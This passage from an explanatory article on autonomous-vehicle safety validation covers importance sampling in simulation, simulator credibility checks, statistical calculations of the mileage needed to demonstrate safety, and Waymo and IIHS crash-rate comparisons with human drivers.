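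If a driver waiting in a side street pulls out dangerously one time in 10,000, and the car being tested crashes in 1% of those cases, the true crash probability is one in a million. The tester makes the driver pull out one time in ten, which is 1,000 times too often, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001. In 100,000 runs there are about 10,000 dangerous moves and 100 crashes. The weighted crashes add up to 0.1, and dividing that by 100,000 gives one in a million. This estimate has a 10% standard error and takes a thousandth of the runs that would be needed if the driver pulled out at the real rate.

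In heavy traffic it is much harder to know which moves to make more likely. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a neural network trained to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous. The network learns by trial and reward, which is difficult when almost nothing in the data is dangerous. The researchers therefore discarded the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle testing centre, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping.

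On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary random testing took 190 million tests to reach the chosen precision, while testing with the trained traffic took an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed roughly 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, but after weighting, the crash rates matched those in natural traffic, including the rates for different types of crash. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. Feng and colleagues report that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across their experiments.

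This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the estimate is "unbiased" only in the sense that it matches, on average, what the same simulator would produce with natural traffic. If real drivers pull out twice as often as the simulated ones, the tester will still underestimate the risk. Importance sampling can also give too low an estimate when the altered traffic rarely produces some kind of crash, because a few thousand tests may include none of that kind. Feng and colleagues got underestimates when they let the traffic model collect its own training data as it changed. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging model.

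Long drives add another difficulty because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for every altered decision. Ten decisions with a ratio of 0.1 each give a weight of one in ten billion, so a crash after all of them hardly counts. Altering as little as possible helps. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) builds on this approach and has only one other vehicle behave unusually at a time, while the rest drive naturally.

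Other methods reduce the number of runs in different ways. Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, the car may come within five metres of another vehicle in one run in 100, within one metre in one in 100 of those, and hit it in one in 100 of the runs that get that close. The probability of a collision is then one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of one in 100. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) trains a quick approximate model on the first tests, uses it to pick regions that are likely to be hazardous, and later uses it to predict the risk of scenarios that nobody ran. Predicting the risk takes little computation, but any errors in the approximate model carry over into the estimate.

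Most of this research used simple or open-source driving software, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where plain random simulation had found none. It then used principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces many measurements to a few patterns, to work out what the failures had in common. These findings are very useful to engineers, but an assessor also needs to know how often the failures would happen on the road, which a search for failures doesn't establish by itself.

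### Whether the simulator deserves belief

Simulated tests are useful only if the simulated car behaves like the real one. The basic check is to run the same scenario in the simulator and on a track, then measure the differences. Suppose the car stops 2.1 metres from a dummy pedestrian in the simulator and 1.6 metres from it on the track. Engineers should look for the reason, which might be late detection, a slower brake or a slippery surface. They should also repeat the track run, because the simulator may be fine if the real car's stopping point varies between 1.5 and 2.2 metres from the dummy. The comparison is fair only if they didn't use the same track runs to tune the simulator.

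*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares virtual and physical tests of driver-assistance systems, with the aim of eventually replacing the physical approval tests.

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates as well as individual runs. A simulator passes if, with a stated confidence, its failure rate is within a chosen tolerance of the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tolerance is two percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. The simulator reaches only 83% confidence, because both rates are uncertain and the road sample is small. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

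They then run 50,000 scenarios and find a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. This range covers only sampling error within the simulator. The tolerated gap between simulator and road is about 14 times as wide as the margin on either side of the estimate.

The check also does not work for crashes. A decent car will have none in 500 road scenarios, so a simulator that cannot produce a crash will match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that confidence in a simulator also has to come from evidence about its physics and how carefully people built it. They add that equal failure rates can come from different failures, and that a simulator that misses real hazards is much worse than one that invents some.

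Learned simulators make this harder. They use a neural network trained on recorded driving to generate traffic or camera images that engineers would otherwise have to program. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) notes that world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop, have shown promising results in software for highway driving. A learned simulator may look very realistic but be least accurate where testers need it most, because a network trained mostly on ordinary driving has had few examples of floods and crashes. If the company trains the car and the simulator on the same recordings, both can have the same gaps. An assessor should therefore ask for comparisons with physical tests in unusual scenes, and not rely on realistic images of normal traffic.

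### The UN credibility checks

The UN rules let manufacturers choose their simulators but require them to document how far anyone can rely on them. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft requires manufacturers to describe each simulator's suitable uses, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also document numerical error estimates and explain any differences between simulated and real results. A June 2026 amendment proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would spell out the duty to state each simulator's scope and limitations.

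The rules don't set a minimum level of realism for simulators. Quality has to be proportionate to the risk, so a crude simulator may be good enough for checking whether a car obeys speed limits, but not whether its cameras can pick out a pedestrian at night. London says there is no threshold because accuracy depends so much on how engineers configure a simulator that comparing products is very hard. His explanation is plausible, although he works for rFpro, which sells simulators and would benefit from strict requirements.

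Without a threshold, the assessment depends heavily on the assessor's expertise. A company could document a large error honestly and then argue that it doesn't matter. Regulators have not settled this in other vehicle rules either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop on letting virtual tests replace physical ones did not decide how to define levels of credibility or what safety margins to require.

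### What a track adds

Track tests use real tyres, brakes and sensors, and a mistake damages a foam dummy instead of injuring a person. But each run takes time to set up, and nobody can stage dense city traffic thousands of times. Balcombe thought regulations could not feasibly prescribe track tests for every combination of system and operating conditions, because officials would have to keep updating the list. Track tests are therefore most useful for checking a sample of simulated results that the assessor chooses.

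Feng and colleagues combined simulation with track testing. They drove a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source system Autoware, on a four-kilometre highway track and on Mcity's urban track, while a computer generated virtual vehicles around it. The car reacted to them as if it were in traffic. This method allows testers to stage dangerous cut-ins with real steering and braking and nobody in the car's path. But it is a poor test of the sensors, because a virtual truck doesn't reflect laser pulses or appear in camera images. In November 2025, NHTSA presented research on validating both this kind of testing and simulation models.

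### Driving with someone ready to take over

In supervised road testing, a trained safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. Because the people and weather are real and unscripted, this is the best way to discover situations missing from the scenario library. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that a clean test drive supports a claim about risk only if the route covers the relevant hazards well enough. Thousands of miles on dry suburban streets, for example, provide little evidence of how the car will handle a storm.

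Companies that test in California have had to report how often the human took over from the car, which is called a disengagement. Feng and colleagues cite a rate of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles for the best cars in the state's 2021 report, compared with about one crash per 530,000 miles for human drivers. They mention that the disengagement rate has been criticized as biased, but say it was arguably the only public statistic for comparing companies. Comparing it with the human crash rate is still misleading, because many disengagements would never have become crashes.

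A falling takeover rate does not prove that a car is getting safer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Some takeovers are unnecessary, as when the driver is nervous or the ride is merely uncomfortable. Dangerous moments can also pass without a takeover, because neither the car nor the driver notices them and luck prevents a crash. As the car improves, the driver also has less to do, pays less attention and trusts the car more.

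Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations in its first year of testing, and the safety driver catches 95 of them. The next year it gets into only 20, but the driver is less attentive and catches 10. The company reports that takeovers fell from 95 to 10, while the number of dangers that nobody caught doubled from 5 to 10. The software did improve, because dangerous situations fell from 100 to 20, and that is what an assessor cares about once the car has no driver. But the takeover count exaggerates the improvement. It could fall just as far if the company moved to easier streets or told its drivers to wait longer before intervening, and publishing it as a measure of safety gives companies a reason to do both.

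The software version awaiting approval has usually been driven the fewest miles, and even an accurate trend can't show that it is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data and found them useful for forecasting and for planning further tests. They warn against using such models to decide whether a car is safe, because an update can make the car worse and the forecast won't change until failures start to appear.

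Takeovers are more useful when analysts examine each one and reconstruct what would have happened without it, as they can with a runtime monitor's false alarms. This lets the company separate takeovers that prevented a collision from those that prevented an awkward pause. Salako and Muhammad cite Schwall and colleagues, who did such reconstructions with records from public roads. An assessor should ask how the company checked the simulator it used, and should ask for separate results for the system's current version.

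## Working out what a number of miles can prove

Once a car drives without a safety driver, the assessor can count crashes, injuries and deaths instead of inferring from takeovers what might have happened. But deaths are so rare per mile, even when people drive, that a record of many millions of miles may contain none.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety. Their benchmarks for human drivers were the American rates for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

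### Miles without a death

Suppose a car's true rate is *F* deaths per mile. The chance of driving a mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If *F* is the highest rate the assessor will accept, she wants this chance to be small, so that a car with a worse rate would be unlikely to produce a clean record. For a confidence level *C*, she sets it equal to 1 − *C* and solves for *n*:

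*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*)/*F*

For 95% confidence, the car needs to drive about 3/*F* miles without a failure, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If *F* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

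| Confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 million miles | 0.9 million | 0.4 million |
| 95% | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 99% | 422 million miles | 6.0 million | 2.4 million |

The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, a car whose fatality rate was exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

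"95% confidence" means that a car with a death rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this record. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the car is safe enough. Cars that are safe enough can also often fail the test. A car with half the death rate allowed by the limit has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of that allowed rate has a 74% chance.

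A test can allow for deaths if it covers more miles. The same reasoning gives 435 million miles if the assessor allows one death, 578 million for two and 711 million for three. But she has to choose how many deaths to allow before the test starts. If a company can aim for 275 million miles without a death and then, after a death, extend the test to 435 million, a car whose death rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

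### Measuring the rate itself

A clean record only puts a ceiling on the death rate. To estimate the rate, the assessor needs deaths to count. As with simulated crashes, the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count, so with *x* deaths the 95% margin is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. For a margin of *δ*, the fleet has to drive

*n* = (1.96/*δ*)²/*F*

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars. Getting within 10% takes four times as many miles. Injuries are much easier to measure. At the human injury rate, 125 million miles are enough to get within 20%.

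A safer car has to drive more miles before its death rate can be estimated with the same relative precision. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would need 88 billion miles. However, the assessor may not need that much precision. If she knew only that the car's rate was between a twentieth and a fifth of the human one, she could still conclude that it was much safer.

### Showing that a car beats human drivers

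Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that a car is better than human drivers. If *H* is the human rate and *F* the car's lower rate, the number is

*n* = *F* × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂)/(*H* − *F*))²

Here *z*₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and *z*₂ sets the power of the test, which is the chance that a car that really is safer will pass. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers has a 50% chance of passing after 5 billion miles (*z*₂ = 0) and an 80% chance after 11 billion (*z*₂ = 0.842). A car that is only 5% safer needs 215 billion miles to have an 80% chance.

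The formula is unreliable for a car that is far safer than people, because its approximation works only when there are more than about 30 deaths. For a car that is 80% safer, it gives 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives a test of 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which such a car would pass 87% of the time.

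These figures are minimums because they treat the death rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than human drivers in one decade could be less safe than them in the next.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the study's 400-year calculation "silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before anyone permits mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars would already be mass operation. He compared this with airliners, where statistics show in retrospect that most types have been safe, but a regulator has to decide whether a new type will be safe.

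### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The published rates imply about 182 crashes in which somebody reported an injury, which is enough to measure the injury-crash rate to within about 15%. Comparing that rate with people's also depends on choosing the right human drivers.

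At the 2013 national rate, however, 271.3 million miles would produce only about three deaths. Even if nobody had died, the record would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that the death rate was no higher than the national one.

People have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old died. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. Waymo said, in an account reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, that this crash happened in Tempe, Arizona,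 and that its car was signalling and slowing for a turn while yielding to a pedestrian.

Another death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage figure covers. A car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

That makes at least two deaths by the end of June. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count, but its figures imply three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, not counting any for which it couldn't obtain a police report. There were therefore probably two or three fatal crashes.

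Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the national rate of 1.09, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7. Average human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the same distance, and they would have two or fewer 43% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for these cities. It covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. Waymo advises against using a national average because risk varies so much from place to place. In its benchmarks, the human rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If the appropriate death rate were twice the national one, average drivers would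 be expected to have about six deaths over the same distance, and they would have two or fewer by luck about 7% of the time.

The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's tally includes every death in any crash that involved one of its cars. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average, a fleet of average drivers would record 4.4 deaths over this distance instead of three. An assessor who overlooks this will judge Waymo too harshly.

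The human death rate includes deaths that the driver could not have prevented. If the assessor leaves the San Francisco and Tempe deaths out of Waymo's record because in both cases somebody ran into a car that was stopped or slowing, she has to leave similar deaths out of the human record too.

One shortcut is to infer deaths from injuries. American roads in 2013 had about 71 reported injuries for each death, so a car with far fewer injuries should also have fewer deaths. This is reasonable supporting evidence, but the ratio may differ for self-driving cars. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and 48 of them began with another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. A fleet with that pattern could have fewer deaths per injury than human drivers do, and another company's cars could have more if they sometimes failed at high speed.

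Waymo added about 17 million driverless miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need another 42 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, though it would take less time if its fleet grew.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

Counting miles in this way leaves out everything the assessor knew before the driving began. A car with a thoroughly tested runtime monitor deserves more initial confidence than one without. Bayesian inference is a standard way to combine such knowledge with new data. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible death rate, then revises those probabilities using the driving record.

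The difficulty is justifying the starting belief, which statisticians call the prior. She may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal", but she can hardly defend a complete curve that assigns a probability to every possible death rate. If she picks a curve because it is mathematically convenient, the details she made up can determine the result, especially when there have been few deaths or none.

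Zhao, Salako and colleagues adapted a method called conservative Bayesian inference to this problem in 2020. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. The calculation then uses the complete set of beliefs that supports the claim least while remaining consistent with what she stated.

Suppose the claim is that the death rate is no higher than *p*, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The design goal, *ε*, is 100 times lower, and the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets it is *θ*. The car then drives *n* miles without a death.

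The least favourable belief has two parts. If the car meets its goal, it only just does so, because an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. If it misses the goal, its death rate is just above *p*. Such a car makes the claim false, but has the best chance of any unacceptable car of getting through the test. The assessor's final confidence *c* then follows from

*c*/(1 − *c*) = *θ*/(1 − *θ*) × exp((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

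The left side is the odds, after the driving, that the claim is true. The first term on the right is the odds before the driving, and the exponential is the factor by which the clean miles multiply them. With these numbers, the odds double every 64 million miles. For 95% confidence, they have to reach 19 to 1.

| Prior confidence | Starting odds | Increase needed | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
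| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 times | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times | 69 million |

A confident assessor therefore needs a quarter of the miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, while a doubtful one needs nearly twice their figure. The middle row is close to their 275 million only because 19 is close to 20, the factor in their calculation. The two kinds of confidence still mean different things, since only the Bayesian kind is a probability that the claim is true.

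### Where the prior confidence comes from

The savings depend on whether the assessor can justify her 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on checks of simple safety subsystems, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks were free of dangerous faults. But the design goal in this example is one death in 9.2 billion miles, which no test programme can confirm directly, so the 90% depends heavily on judgement.

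Strigini, a co-author of the 2020 study, accepts that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood made a similar argument about airliners. They found that the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence that an airliner would have no more than one accident in a billion hours.

The goal is also poorly suited to a count of all deaths, because somebody can hit even a well-driven car at 95 mph while it waits at a red light. A fleet that met the goal for all deaths would have about one chance in 2,300 of being involved in two or more over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. An assessor using such an ambitious goal should restrict it to deaths that the system helped to cause, and restrict the human benchmark in the same way.

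### What one death does to the calculation

A single death raises the required mileage much more in the conservative calculation than in the classical one. Under the conservative calculation, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles if nobody dies, but about 1.6 billion if one person does. The classical requirement rises from 275 million miles to 435 million.

This happens because the least favourable belief changes with the evidence. When nobody has died, it is the belief that a car meeting its goal only just meets it. After a death, it is the belief that such a car is almost perfect, because the death is then strong evidence that this car doesn't meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues set the limit of perfection at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for things like a tyre failing on a highway. This limit makes no difference to the requirement when nobody has died, but after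 a death, the requirement drops from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million if the assessor can argue that no car could do better than one in 10¹² miles.

The method gives too optimistic a result when an assessor uses the worst case for one claim to support another. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a starting belief is conservative only for a particular claim. If the assessor asks whether the rate is acceptable, the worst case is a car just above the acceptable rate. If she asks how many deaths to expect, a much deadlier car may be worse, because it would kill more people.

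### Logs that omit the type of failure

A runtime monitor's log can mislead an assessor if it doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad calculated how large the effect can be.

In the example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in nine billion. She also assumes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. As long as no failures occur, both kinds of log lead to the same conclusion, because there are none to label.

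Then the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions, and the assessor's confidence drops below the 95% she requires. If the log records the type of failure, she needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to get back to 95%. If the log omits the type, the calculation gives about a thousandth of that number.

If 3,000 cars drove constantly, each with a monitor making ten decisions a second, the monitors would take between ten and eleven years to make 10 trillion decisions. With the less detailed log, the company could declare the monitor trustworthy again after four days.

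A single death has its effect for a similar reason. If the failure was a missed danger, a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would raise an occasional false alarm but almost never miss a danger, which would make this failure strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure can't reason this way. If an assessor knows the type of failure and can't rule out that good monitors never make that type of error, no number of correct decisions will restore her confidence.

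These are worst cases, and an assessor with more evidence about each type of error could justify a smaller requirement. The example also counts a monitor's decisions, which nobody can convert directly into miles or deaths. If the log doesn't record the type of each error, the assessor can still repeat the calculation for every possible combination of false alarms and missed dangers, then use the lowest confidence she gets.

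### Same car, same roads, separate events

All these calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of one unchanged system, but Waymo's total combines many software releases. The company explains that splitting the data by release would leave too few miles for each, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. The combined total is a fair basis for judging the service's effect on safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the software in the cars today.

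Suppose the current version has driven 30 million miles, about what the fleet drove every two months in late 2025. If it were as deadly as the average driver, it would still have a 72% chance of having killed nobody. Whoever decides whether to renew the car's approval should also decide how much to count miles driven by earlier versions.

The miles also have to resemble the driving the assessor wants to approve. Waymo limits its published comparisons to surface streets because its cars have driven few freeway miles. None of its five areas gets much snow. If only 1% of a fleet's 300 million miles were on freeways, it would have driven 3 million miles there. At the national rate, that distance would average 0.03 deaths, so having none would show almost nothing about the fleet's safety on freeways.

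The formulas also assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If every fatal crash killed two people, the same death rate would mean half as many crashes, and the 275 million miles would become 550 million. A software fault shared by the whole fleet is a more serious problem. Suppose a fault appears only in a kind of storm that hits a city about once in five years. A fleet driving there for one year has roughly an 80% chance of never encountering such a storm. Using 10,000 cars instead of 100 would add miles without changing that chance.

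Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem using a safety system for a nuclear power plant. Their model adds the probability that one failure directly follows another. When that probability is high, failures come in bunches separated by long runs without failures. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first trial never fails during the test, so a million passed trials are no better evidence than one. They concluded that assuming trials are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

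Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study includes a similar check. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing record without failures at first raises her worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it, because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that the system has met only easy conditions.

Strigini agrees that these assumptions are normally wrong, but thinks the calculations are worth doing. If a company's miles can't support its claim even when every mile is counted as fully relevant, the company is claiming too much. If they can, the assessor still has to find out how many storms, seasons and software versions the miles cover.

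## Comparing the road record with human drivers

Whether Waymo's injury-crash rate is good depends on the human benchmark, meaning the crash rate of the human drivers used for comparison. A careless comparison can make the same cars look dangerous or almost perfect.

Most American crash data on driverless cars comes from a Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*). A crash falls under the order if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact.

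*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS study, includes 372 crashes on public roads that Waymo reported for its driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024. The cars drove 50 million miles over that period, so they had 7.4 crashes per million miles. Police in the same urban areas recorded 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's recorded rate is 83% higher, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Waymo had to report even scratched bumpers, which people rarely call the police about.

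### Making the two sides comparable

Both sides of the comparison need the same definition of a crash. One solution is to count only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. Another is to read every company report and keep only the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

Police records are incomplete even for injury crashes, about 32% of which American drivers fail to report. To correct for this, an analyst divides the police count by 0.68. If police recorded 68 injury crashes, about 100 probably happened.

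The human benchmark also has to cover similar places and roads. Waymo takes its benchmark from passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Dense areas tend to have higher crash rates, so an unweighted county average would be too low for a taxi service that operates mainly downtown.

As with deaths, the human benchmark has to be based on the number of vehicles that crash, not the number of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the number of crashes would cut the human rate nearly in half and shrink IIHS's 68% reduction to about 43%.

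Waymo and IIHS both count crashes regardless of who caused them. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes in their final count. Comparing just those 10 with the human rate, which includes blameless drivers too, would unfairly make the cars look 95% safer than people.

### Waymo's own comparison

The Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They sorted crashes into 11 types. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate of intersection crashes that set off an airbag was 91% lower (76% to 98%).

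Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. No crash type was significantly more common than for human drivers, but some types are so rare that a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover nearly five times as many miles. Its cars had about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the about 1,023 that average drivers would have had. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common, and crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

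| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
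| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. Rear-end crashes have fallen much less and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

IIHS did the comparison independently with a different method. Teoh and colleagues started with every report on Level 4 vehicles filed under the federal order from July 2021 to December 2024, then removed those that didn't belong.

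| Step | Left |
|---|---|
| All records | 1,692 |
| Remove duplicates | 977 |
| Remove incidents off public roads, with the automation off, or that weren't really crashes, and two without a usable description | 736 |
| Keep those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Keep Waymo's | 89 |
| Keep those with no human driver in the car | 64 |

In the fourth step, the researchers read each company's description of the incident and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They always assumed so if an airbag had gone off. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the researchers treated the injury as unlikely to have led to a police report. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case where two did not agree.

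Sixty-four crashes in 49.957 million miles is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The square-root rule for counts gives a 95% interval of 64 ± 1.96 × √64, or about 48 to 80 crashes. Dividing by the mileage gives about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, which is 61% to 76% below the human rate. IIHS reports an interval of 60% to 75%. The human rate comes from more than 900,000 crashes, so its random error is negligible.

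This interval accounts only for chance, and the researchers may also have misjudged some reports. They marked 39 of the 64 crashes as "maybe". Counting only the other 25 would raise the reduction to 88%. Waymo's record would be no better than that of human drivers if it had 203 crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 reports.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against the federal data, which showed signs of police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they had rejected. They take this as evidence that they counted too many crashes. But they rejected so many that 16% of them is still a large number. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, police would have been involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, and the reduction would be 59%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because police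 may get involved in a robotaxi's minor bump that a human driver would never have reported to them.

### Results in four cities

The overall figure combines four cities with very different amounts of driving. The intervals in the table come from an exact calculation, because the square-root rule is unreliable for small counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate and 95% interval | Human rate | Difference |
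|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | 3% more |

The Austin result shows almost nothing because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over that distance. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than expected from the company's benchmark.

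The difference in San Francisco is small and only just statistically significant, partly because of the human benchmark. IIHS used the whole urbanized area, which includes surrounding places such as Oakland, while Waymo then operated roughly within San Francisco itself. If drivers crash more often in the city than around it, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage there is larger than 35%. The Phoenix benchmark may be too high. Arizona's threshold for recording a crash was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its police records may include more minor crashes.

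The mix of cities also differs. Los Angeles makes up about 41% of the human miles but about 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### Why Waymo says 82% and IIHS says 68%

The two percentages differ mainly because they cover different sets of crashes. IIHS's 68% reduction is for all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% is for crashes with a reported injury. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%.

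The percentages match closely, but the underlying rates differ widely. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, whereas IIHS counts 0.28 and 1.51. Waymo includes minor injuries that IIHS judged unlikely to be reported to the police, and adds unreported crashes to the human rate. This makes both of its rates about two and a half times the IIHS rates, so the percentage difference between its cars and human drivers is almost the same.

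Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes makes it possible to compare the two human benchmarks directly. The table shows injury crashes per million miles.

| City | IIHS | Waymo, uncorrected | Waymo, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 1.69 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.21 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 4.56 | 6.71 |

The benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high. The different boundaries and Waymo's weighting towards busy areas probably explain much of this gap, which matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had.

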